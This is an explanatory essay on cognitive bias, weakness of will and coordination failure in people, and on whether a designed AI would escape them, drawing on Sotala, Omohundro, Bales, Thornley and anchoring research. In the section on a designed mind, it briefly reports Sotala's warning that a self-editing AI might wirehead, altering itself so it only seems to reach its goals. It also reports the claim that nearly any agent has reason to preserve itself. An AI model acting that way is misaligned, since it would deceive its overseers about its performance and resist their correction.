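# Cognitive bias, weakness of will and coordination failure in people, and whether an AI would be free of them

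## Three kinds of failure and how each is measured

Cognitive bias, akrasia and coordination failure are three ways people end up worse off than they need to be. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as probability theory. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting freely and knowingly against one's own judgment of what is best. Coordination failure occurs when a group ends up with one outcome although every member would prefer another that the group could have reached. Psychologists have studied bias intensively since the 1970s. Philosophers have argued about akrasia since Plato, whose Socrates denied that it could happen. Coordination failure is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a designed mind would be free of all three.

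All three kinds of failure can occur in one working week. Ruth prices jobs for a building firm. On Monday she estimates the cost of a school roof about a tenth too low, as she usually does. On Wednesday she judges that finishing a safety report is the best use of her afternoon, but she sorts old site photographs instead, thinking throughout that she should be writing. On Friday she stays on the firm's old scheduling system because she expects her colleague Daniel to, and he stays because he expects the same of her, though both would be better off on the new one. Neither has updated the price list they both use.

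### Bias and noise

To call Monday's estimate biased, one needs a standard independent of Ruth's judgment, which here is the final bill. In other cases the standard is a rule of logic or probability, or decision theory's rule that one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. One also needs more than one estimate, because a single estimate can miss by chance, while bias is the part of the error that stays in the same direction across estimates.

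The remaining part is noise, unsystematic scatter in judgments that ought to be the same. The psychologist Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, used a bathroom scale to distinguish noise from bias. A scale is biased if it reads too high on average and noisy if it gives a different weight each time you step on it, and a cheap one is probably both. His co-author Olivier Sibony, in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, stressed the word "unwanted" in his definition of noise. His example was that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong.

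Suppose two offices of Ruth's firm each ask five estimators to price the same job, which will in fact cost £100,000.

| Office | Five estimates | Average error (bias) | Variance around the office's own average (noise) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | −10 | 2 | 102 |
| South | 86, 93, 100, 107, 114 | 0 | 98 | 98 |

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which gives 100 + 2 for North and 0 + 98 for South. The two offices are about equally inaccurate but need opposite remedies. Adding 10 to every North estimate cuts its error from 102 to 2, but no fixed correction reduces South's. Averaging each office's five estimates gives exactly 100 for South but leaves North at 90, still 10 too low. Anyone can compute South's scatter from the estimates alone, but measuring North's bias requires knowing what the job actually cost. Five estimators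 who agree may share an error, like the rifle team that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, whose shots land so consistently off target that one could predict where the next will land.

### Akrasia, ignorance and a change of mind

Ruth's failure on Wednesday is measured against her own judgment. In a 1970 paper that is central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave three conditions for akrasia. A person acts akratically if she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Her judgment need not be correct or moral, and she need not be giving in to a vulgar temptation. Berkich's *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* (2006) discusses Davidson's story of a man who throws a fallen branch from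 a park path into a hedge. On the tram home, he worries that the branch may still endanger walkers. After some thought he concludes that he had better stay on the tram, but he gets off anyway to put the branch back.

Accidents, ignorance and changes of mind can all look like akrasia from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* gives two cases in which someone acts against their own judgment unintentionally. A parent resolves not to turn on the light over a sleeping baby, then sneezes and hits the switch by accident. A man thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar but sends one to Margery Eveningstar, not knowing that they are the same woman. Ruth would also have acted from ignorance on Wednesday if she had not known that the report was due. If she had decided at two o'clock that the photographs mattered more, she would have changed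 her mind and been acting on her judgment at the time. What she did that afternoon is akratic only if it conflicted with the judgment she held as she acted.

Richard Holton, another philosopher, thinks this misses what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. He defines it as unreasonably giving up a resolution, which is an intention formed to resist an expected temptation. By this definition, Ruth can be weak-willed even if she persuades herself at two o'clock to change her mind. The difference matters for experiments because recording a plan and its later reversal is much easier than finding out what somebody believes at the moment of acting.

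Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, and Davidson showed why it can seem impossible by setting out two plausible principles. The first is that whoever judges a better than b wants a more than b. The second is that whoever wants a more, and believes herself free to do either, will do a if she intentionally does either. Together these seem to imply that nobody freely and intentionally does b while judging a to be better. R. M. Hare accepted that conclusion. He held that people who seem akratic either cannot help themselves or say "ought" merely to report what others would say. J. L. Austin's counterexample is a diner at an Oxford high table who calmly takes two segments of an ice-cream bombe when there is only one for each guest. Davidson's own solution distinguishes judging that a is better all things considered from judging outright that a is better. A detective can hold that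 the evidence so far points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect did it. Similarly, a person can hold that her reasons, taken together, favour a without concluding that a is better. If she then does b, she is irrational but does not contradict herself. Michael Bratman found this account too narrow. In his plausible example, Sam has been drinking wine the night before an early start, says outright that it would be best to abstain, and keeps drinking. Most philosophers since have agreed with Bratman that people can act against such an outright judgment.

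Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method that *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) traces to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. This method cannot detect akrasia, because it counts whatever Ruth did on Wednesday as what she preferred. To detect it, an experimenter has to record both what a person judges best and what she does, as close together in time as possible. Even then, the number of akratic acts doesn't show how often people end up worse off, because an akratic act can be the right choice. In Nomy Arpaly's example, Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry, believes she should persevere but quits on impulse, and she is right to quit because the subject never suited her.

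### Two payoff tables

The failure on Friday can happen even if nobody is biased or weak-willed, because it comes from how the choices combine. The payoff table below shows this. In each cell, the first number is Ruth's payoff and the second is Daniel's. Higher numbers are better, and each person cares only about their own payoff.

The scheduling system is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

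| | Daniel switches | Daniel stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth switches** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ruth stays** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both switch or both stay, neither gains by being the only one to change. This is a coordination problem, in which people would all gain from matching their actions but may settle on the worse match. Let p be the probability Ruth assigns to Daniel switching. Switching is then worth 4p to her and staying is worth 3, so she should switch if p is above three quarters. If Daniel promises to switch and she believes him, that is enough for her to switch too, and Daniel then does best by keeping his word.

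The price list creates a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

| | Daniel updates | Daniel does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth updates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ruth does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Updating is worth 3p to Ruth, while not updating is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is 1 more at every value of p. Even if she trusts Daniel completely (p = 1), she gets 4 instead of 3 by free riding, that is, by taking the benefit of his contribution without making one. Daniel faces the same payoffs, so both end up with 1 even though they reason flawlessly. In a social dilemma like this, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if nobody contributes. The solution is to change the payoffs. If the firm takes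 2 points from anyone who skips the update, not updating is worth 3p − 1, and contributing becomes the better choice at every p. Repeated dealings can have the same effect when each person has future help to lose.

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows which game the players are in. Outside the laboratory, the parties may disagree about which game they are in. This matters because a promise that would secure cooperation in a stag hunt does little in a prisoner's dilemma.

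### The dispute over the standard for bias

Akrasia is measured against the person's own standard, and coordination failure against the group's preferences. Bias has to be measured against an outside standard, and psychologists have argued for more than thirty years about which one to use. The best-known test case is Linda, a character invented by Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky. She is single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. Asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable than the first. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

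In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most such "errors" don't violate probability theory. Frequentists, a large school of statisticians, define probability as a long-run frequency, and by that definition one particular woman's occupation has no probability. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean "plausible". When people are asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the mistake largely disappears.

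Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that they had discovered this effect of wording themselves. In their problem about a health survey, 65% of people broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages and 25% when they estimated counts. They then ran a new test that kept the counts but asked each group about only one category. One group of Stanford students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, and their median answer fell in the range 13 to 20. A separate group estimated how many are feminist bank tellers, and their median answer was "more than 50". The groups had only about thirty students each, but the gap is wide. It suggests that people avoid the error when they notice that one set contains the other, and that asking for counts helps because it makes this easy to notice.

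Studies of overconfidence had a similar result. People who say they are 90% sure of an answer may be right only about 75% of the time. Gigerenzer argued that this overconfidence disappears when people are asked how many questions they got right. In one study that Kahneman and Tversky cite, students answered 72% of questions correctly. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, nine points too high, but when asked afterwards how many they had got right, they guessed 63%, nine points too low.

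Gigerenzer's deeper objection, which applies beyond the Linda problem, is to what *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) calls "unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning". In *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), which he describes as a contestant's view, he argues that probability theory and expected utility apply in small worlds, where one can list every possible event and consequence in advance. Roulette is such a world, but the launch of a new product is not. Even some well-defined problems cannot be solved by checking every option. The number of round trips through 61 towns, for example, exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. In such conditions, he argues, a good rule of thumb is one that works in its environment, whether or not it is consistent. He also questions whether inconsistency loses people money. In theory, a person who prefers A to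 B, B to C and C to A will keep paying to swap one for another. He and two colleagues found over 100 studies of such circular preferences, but no evidence that anybody had actually lost money this way. This counts against loose claims that irrationality is ruinous, though studies designed to record preferences may have had no means of detecting such losses.

Each side has the stronger case on a different kind of question. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people would rather bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller than on her being a bank teller. It is hard to think of an environment that rewards this choice, since the first bet can win only when the second does too. They also pointed out that ten of the twelve biases in their 1974 survey involve no subjective probabilities. One of the ten is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's estimate toward it, and an experimenter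 can check that estimate against a measured quantity. So when a question has a computable or measurable answer, a systematic departure from it is an error. For an open-ended decision, the fairer test is how well the decision rule performs. Computer science has the same division. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that researchers there share no single definition of a rational agent, and that some ask only for the best decision that limited time and computation allow.

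### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing. The network predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. The network picks up human knowledge and, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note of systems that learn from human data, human biases. Next, people write sample answers and rate the model's own attempts, and the developers adjust the network towards answers that raters prefer, which are not always the true ones. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or computer code, and training strengthens whatever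 led to success. Much of this training goes into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Such a model only produces text, but a developer can turn it into an AI agent by placing it in a loop with tools. The software treats some of the output as commands (search for this, edit that file, move left), carries them out, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Both kinds of measurement described above still work. The model usually picks its words at random, weighted by probability, so an experimenter can ask it the same question a hundred times and separate bias from noise. The experimenter also has a record of which action the agent said was best and which command it gave, and can compare the two, as with Ruth. Whether a mismatch counts as akrasia depends on whether a model can judge or act freely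 at all. The term "knowing-doing gap", meaning the shortfall between stating the right action and taking it, applies either way.

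## The argument that a designed mind would lack human handicaps

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists the advantages that a mind running on a computer might have over a human one. It covers uploads, which are hypothetical human minds copied into software, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Many of the advantages involve speed and memory, but three correspond to bias, weakness of will and failure to cooperate. Sotala thinks an AGI might have no human biases, would not have to get bored or tired, and could cooperate perfectly with copies of itself.

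### Sotala's reasons and conditions

Sotala traces human bias to the way human minds came about. Some biases are shortcuts that suit a brain with limited computing power, or an environment that has since changed. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far, and consider why growth might slow only if they stop to think about it. Sotala cites a finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the belief after an event that one saw it coming. He takes this as a sign that limited computing power causes at least some human error. Other biases may have helped people socially, because a person who sincerely expects to succeed attracts allies. An AGI could have more hardware, could rewrite its shortcuts, and has no ancestors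 who needed allies, so Sotala concludes that it "might never have the biases in the first place".

This argument leaves out the biases that language models pick up from human writing. Sotala thought an AGI's mind might be little or nothing like a human's. But a language model can learn the growth-rate shortcut from the many people who used it in print, however powerful its hardware.

Sotala's claim about weakness of will is narrower. People procrastinate, get bored, tire and burn out, and a mind that did none of this would have a clear advantage. An upload would inherit these problems, although its operators could save a copy in a rested state and restore it whenever the upload tired. An AGI's designers would not have to build in boredom. That would remove some common causes of weakness of will, but it can occur without them, as when Austin's diner, neither tired nor bored, calmly takes two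 portions of the ice-cream bombe. Sotala also warns that a mind able to edit its own motives might alter itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals, a fault called wireheading, and then have no wish to undo the change. The blogger Scott Alexander has gone further and predicted weak-willed AI.

Sotala's discussion of cooperation starts from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work on public goods, which are benefits that a group cannot deny to any of its members. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference, so selfish members free ride even though they all want the good. Sotala regards self-interest as a product of evolution that a designer could leave out. He grants that nearly any agent has a reason to preserve itself, since it can pursue its goals only while it exists, but he argues that losing one copy of an agent hardly threatens a goal that many copies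 share.

The payoff tables for Ruth and Daniel show how far a shared goal would help. Suppose two copies of one system take their places, and each cares only about the sum of the two payoffs. With the price list, updating yields a total of 6 if the other copy updates and 4 if it doesn't, while not updating yields 4 and 2 in the same two cases. Updating is better by 2 either way, so the social dilemma disappears. With the scheduling system, the better choice still depends on what the other copy does. Switching yields 8 if the other copy switches and 3 if it stays, while staying yields 3 and 6. A copy that assigns probability p to the other switching should switch if 8p + 3(1 − p) exceeds 3p + 6(1 − p), which happens when p is above three eighths.

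The threshold for Ruth was three quarters, so a shared goal makes coordination easier. But two copies with the same goal can still both stay on the worse system if each expects the other to. To avoid that, they have to predict each other or communicate. Sotala expects copies to communicate well because they would attach the same meanings to the same words. Researchers have since tested teams made of copies of one model.

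Sotala calls it an open question how far anyone could realise these advantages. Overcoming bias depends on ample hardware and on minds that are easy to understand and modify. Perfect cooperation also depends on modifiable minds, and on designers leaving self-interest out. If designers cannot work out how a whole mind will behave from how its parts behave, improving it becomes a slow search through variations. Language models come closer to meeting the hardware condition than to being easy to understand and modify. Developers can change a model's behaviour with further training, but its shortcuts are spread across a vast set of numbers, so neither a developer nor the model itself can correct them by editing a line of code.

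### A system that repairs itself

Four years before Sotala's paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system would get rid of its irrationality even if it started out irrational. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he considered what a capable system would do if it could change its own program. An improvement to the program helps with everything the system does afterwards, whatever its goal, so the system has a strong reason to look for improvements. Irrational choices waste resources that could serve the goal, so removing their causes is an improvement. People are less able to do this. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) observed that we don't yet understand our own mental "machine code" and rely on techniques such as therapy, hypnosis and drugs.

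Omohundro counted a system as exploited if it loses resources and gains nothing it values in return. He held that any agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Such behaviour is coherent. The simplest way to be incoherent is to have circular preferences.

Suppose an agent has an apple and £100. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and it will pay £1 to swap anything for something it prefers. A trader offers it three swaps in turn.

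| Swap | Agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | £100 |
| Apple for banana | Banana | £99 |
| Banana for carrot | Carrot | £98 |
| Carrot for apple | Apple | £97 |

The agent regards every swap as an improvement, but each round leaves it with the apple it started with and £3 less. After 33 rounds of this money pump, it has £1 left. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because the banana's utility would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's, which would make the apple's utility higher than itself.

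Reversing any one of the three preferences stops the pump. If the agent preferred the carrot to the apple, it would refuse the third swap and keep the carrot and £98. Logic does not determine which preference to reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes this point about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). There are at least six consistent ways to rank the toppings, and any of them keeps a person from paying for swaps that lead back to the original topping.

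Contradictory probabilities can also guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent believes there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 10% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. It will sell a ticket for £5 that pays the buyer £100 if she is a teller, and buy a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if she is a feminist teller. After both trades, it is down £5. If Linda is a feminist teller, the two payouts cancel out. If she isn't a teller, neither ticket pays. If she is a teller but not a feminist, the agent loses another £100. It therefore loses at least £5 in every case, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

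Not every bias can be exploited like this. An agent that always expects a £100,000 roof to cost £90,000 can be coherent. Somebody who knows building costs better will usually win money from it, but no set of trades guarantees a loss. A self-improving system would have good reason to correct this error too, but it would need evidence about roofs to find it, because checking its own judgments for contradictions would not be enough. Omohundro's argument about exploitation therefore applies to a bias only where the bias produces incoherence.

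Omohundro noted that markets and natural selection also penalise irrational agents, but only for faults that a competitor is currently exploiting. This may partly explain why Gigerenzer and his colleagues found many studies of circular preferences in people but no evidence that people lost money through them. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would consider every possible vulnerability and remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Later criticism showed that his argument depends heavily on that condition.

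### What would remove an inconsistency that nobody exploits

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that full immunity to exploitation would be worth what an agent must give up for it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), he argues that an agent gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that never happens. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to profit from them, and have the right goods. If an agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can take advantage. Coherent preferences also don't protect against most of what people ordinarily call exploitation. Fraudsters use false information, skilled investors use better information, and powerful states use threats, all of which work on an agent with fully coherent preferences.

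Making a system coherent also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as teaching it about financial markets. And the system may have a reason not to want the repair. Suppose the fruit-swapping agent can design its own successor. If the successor prefers carrots to apples, nobody can pump it, but it will sometimes pay to have a carrot instead of an apple. The present agent prefers the apple, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse. Reversing either of the other two preferences causes the same problem. If nobody is likely to pump it, the agent may do better by its own standard to stay as it is. Bales's objection assumes that the agent cares about what happens regardless of who brings it about, as a self-improving system with a goal in the outside world usually would.

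Bales also points to institutions that have remained exploitable despite heavy competition. Suppose a company board of three chooses among plans X, Y and Z by majority vote. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Many boards still vote this way, presumably because the circles seldom do much harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Bales treats the example as suggestive, and it is only that, since a board is a group with conflicting aims and an AI might not be.

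Some inconsistencies do harm even if nobody exploits them. Omohundro's example is an agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It drives round in circles, wasting time and energy. A system that behaved like this during training would score badly, and the training would tend to correct it. Bales therefore suggests that training may bring a system close to coherence in situations similar to the ones it met in training. But training would not correct an inconsistency that never lowers a score in this way. Developers could search for such inconsistencies, and a self-improving system could search for its own, but the effort would go toward preventing a loss that might never occur.

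Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push AGI towards coherence, especially in common situations and where people could take advantage of it. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had defended a similar position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She was replying to Rohin Shah, who had denied that coherence arguments show that advanced AI will consistently pursue goals. Neither Bales's claim nor Grace's establishes how much inconsistency would remain, because the push towards coherence could be too weak to remove all of it.

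Bales's last objection is that an observer who is free to choose the utilities can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Perhaps the fruit-swapper values a banana at noon more than an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock more than a banana at one, and an apple at two more than a carrot at two. Then it got what it wanted each time and wasted nothing. Calling its preferences circular assumes that the time of day doesn't change what each item is worth to it. A test of coherence therefore has to specify in advance which options count as the same.

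### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, questions whether the mathematics supports Omohundro's conclusion at all. The theorem behind it, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B in the agent's eyes, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
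- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.

An agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) points out that this theorem has nothing to do with losing money. Connecting the two requires a separate argument for each condition, showing that breaking it leads to a loss. Bales finds no such argument for continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same to escape a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end, which may be strange but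 does not guarantee a loss.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a person has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. It probably wouldn't, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. By contrast, she is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, since an extra dollar in either pot would make her prefer that one.

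Gaps in a person's preferences seem to make her exploitable. If she has the egg and a dollar, she might swap them for the album, since she has no preference between the two. She might then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This never requires her to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the policy blocks every money pump of this kind if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do later.

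One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* offered a small theorem to show that such theorems do exist. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay, positive or negative, to move from any possible world to any other, and suppose it can't be money-pumped, meaning that no round trip ever makes it pay in total. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't show that an agent must maximise one expected utility. The commenter agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but found the definition odd and thought that others had already raised the problem about completeness.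 In another comment, a reader objected that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of establishing the result. Bales also disagrees with Thornley in part, because he suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to predict how an AGI will behave.

None of these replies shows that an agent must be open to a sure loss if it doesn't maximise the expected value of a single utility function. The case against circular preferences still stands, since Thornley doesn't dispute it. An agent with circular preferences can lose nearly all its money to a patient trader. But an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good policy need not lose anything, so these gaps need not be a handicap even though they depart from one mathematical ideal.

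### Finite minds need shortcuts

Even if a system had every reason to be coherent, it might not have the computing power. Suppose an agent evaluates each option in every possible state of the world, and a list of yes-or-no facts defines those states. Each added fact doubles the number of states, so ten facts give 1,024 and sixty give about a billion billion. Doubling the computer's speed therefore lets it consider only one more fact in the same time. Real problems often have structure that reduces the work, and Bales notes that an agent can also describe the world more coarsely, though this misses some of the world's complexity. But a coarser description is itself a shortcut, and it will lead to errors when the missing details matter.

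The economist Wim Naudé therefore applies the idea of bounded rationality to machines as well as people. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who wanted economists to study agents with limited knowledge and ability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes one way to measure the limit. Before thinking about a particular case, an agent has some probability p₀ of choosing each option, which is in effect its habit. Thinking changes each probability to a new one, p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the total change in bits, as the sum of p × log₂(p/p₀) over the options. A limited agent can change its probabilities by only a certain number of bits.

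This limit can produce bias even in a simple task. Suppose a machine sorts parcels into two vans. Van A is right for 90% of parcels, so by default the machine chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. When A is right, choosing it with certainty takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. When B is right, certainty takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If the machine can use only 1 bit on each parcel, it can send every A parcel to the right van, but it can raise its probability of choosing B for a B parcel only to about 58%. It will sort about 96% of parcels correctly, which is the best it can do with that default and limit. It is still biased, because its errors are systematic and always send B parcels to van A.

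Psychologists including Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths call the best use of limited time and computation "resource rationality", and psychologists have proposed a resource-rational explanation of anchoring. The parcel example partly supports Sotala, because with a budget of 3.4 bits the machine would make no mistakes. But people tend to give more powerful systems harder problems, and then the limit matters again. If every finite mind needs shortcuts, an AI whose limits differ from ours should make different errors. A person learns from one lifetime of experience and can hold only a few things in mind at once. A language model learns from far more text than anybody could read, but it does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment it produces, so it will probably go wrong when a question needs more steps than that allows, unless it writes out intermediate steps.

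Training on human writing makes this prediction harder to test. A model may copy a shortcut that made sense for people with small memories, even though its own memory isn't small. If a model and people make the same error, the cause could be the training text or a limit they share. Giving the model more time to work on the question can help tell these causes apart, because an error due to too little computation should shrink, while a copied one may persist.

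### Measuring coherence in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited preferences from existing language models, computed utilities from those preferences, and tested whether they were coherent in the sense that expected utility theory requires. It also examined how the models valued future outcomes and at what rates they would exchange one good for another. It concluded that the models have coherent value systems that emerge in training and are more than repeated biases from the training data.

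If that is right, models can become fairly coherent without repairing themselves in the way Omohundro imagined. It would also be some evidence against a worry Bales raises, that making a system more intelligent could make it less coherent. Many animals come closer than people do to meeting the conditions of expected utility theory, possibly because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep in order.

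How much such a result means depends on how the researchers ask the questions. In the simplest test, they ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes and check for circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three outcomes there are eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would give a circle a quarter of the time. A lower rate is evidence of some order in the answers, but the order might come from the questionnaire. If the researchers always listed the outcomes in alphabetical order, a model that always picked the first option would appear to have a perfectly consistent ranking. Asking each question in both orders would expose this. The researchers also have to repeat each question, to separate inconsistency from noise.

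Thornley's distinction raises a further difficulty, because a test that forces the model to pick one of two options will record a preference even where there is a gap. To find gaps, a tester would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choices shift, as with the egg and the extra dollar. A model with flawless results could still underestimate the cost of every roof. It could also answer a questionnaire consistently and then do something else when it has tools and a task. Coherence is one part of what Sotala and Omohundro predicted, and evidence for it does not show that a model is accurate, acts on its preferences or cooperates.

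### Three predictions to test

Researchers can test Sotala's claim about bias by asking people and a model the same questions, many times each, and comparing their average errors. The questions need computable or measurable answers. If Sotala is right, the model's average error should be close to zero where people's is not. If the model has learned its biases from us, its errors should lean the same way as ours. If its errors come from its own limits, they should follow a different pattern and shrink when it has more time to compute. The questions must be new, because a model may have read the answers to famous ones like the Linda problem.

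If Sotala is right about weakness of will, an AI agent that names an action as best will carry it out in its next command, unless new information arrives in between. The researcher has to confirm that the agent is able to carry out the action, since failing through lack of skill isn't weakness of will in people either. Frequent mismatches between the named action and the next command would count against Sotala, even if the agent never showed anything like boredom. So would mismatches that became more common as a task went on, which one might attribute to fatigue in a person.

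If copies with a shared goal cooperate perfectly, they should contribute fully to a public good without any threat of punishment. They should also settle on the better outcome in a coordination problem, where a shared goal alone is not enough. Free riding would refute Sotala if the copies all had the same goal for the group, but not if the experimenter had told each copy to maximise its own score, because that instruction drops his condition that the copies have no self-interest.

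## Anchoring in people and in language models

Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. It is a good first test of Sotala's claim about bias because a single ratio can express the result for both people and machines.

### The wheel of fortune

In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people estimated percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% for the group that got 10 and 45% for the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

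Jacowitz and Kahneman later expressed such results as an anchoring index, which is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a calibration group answer with no anchor. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that a low anchor is about equally extreme whatever units the question uses. When they asked about the length of the Mississippi, the median answer was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after an anchor of 70, and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,000. The anchoring index is the difference between the two anchored medians divided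 by the difference between the anchors, here 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. It measures how far anchors move people's estimates, which can differ from how much error they add. In this case the high anchor brought the typical estimate closer to the truth, because the river is well over 2,000 miles long.

### How well the effect replicates

The Many Labs project, which Klein (2014) led, reran studies of 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Four of its questions came from Jacowitz and Kahneman. The averages below come from the project's raw data, and the index uses means instead of medians.

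| Question | Anchors | Mean estimates | Index | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

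All four effects were statistically significant in every one of the 36 samples, which few findings in psychology can match. The original 1995 study had a smaller effect, 0.93 standard deviations, but that figure came from a different design, and the raw gaps between estimates were wider in that study. The project also told people either that Everest was higher than 2,000 feet or that it was lower than 45,500 feet, instead of asking them whether it was higher or lower than the given figure. Both statements are true and gave participants a little information, so part of the shift in their estimates may be sensible inference.

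*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But effects varied enormously between studies, and they were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured something other than what people were estimating, or merely happened to be nearby. The most famous demonstration of anchoring, the wheel of fortune, used a random number, so it is one of the kinds with the weakest later evidence.

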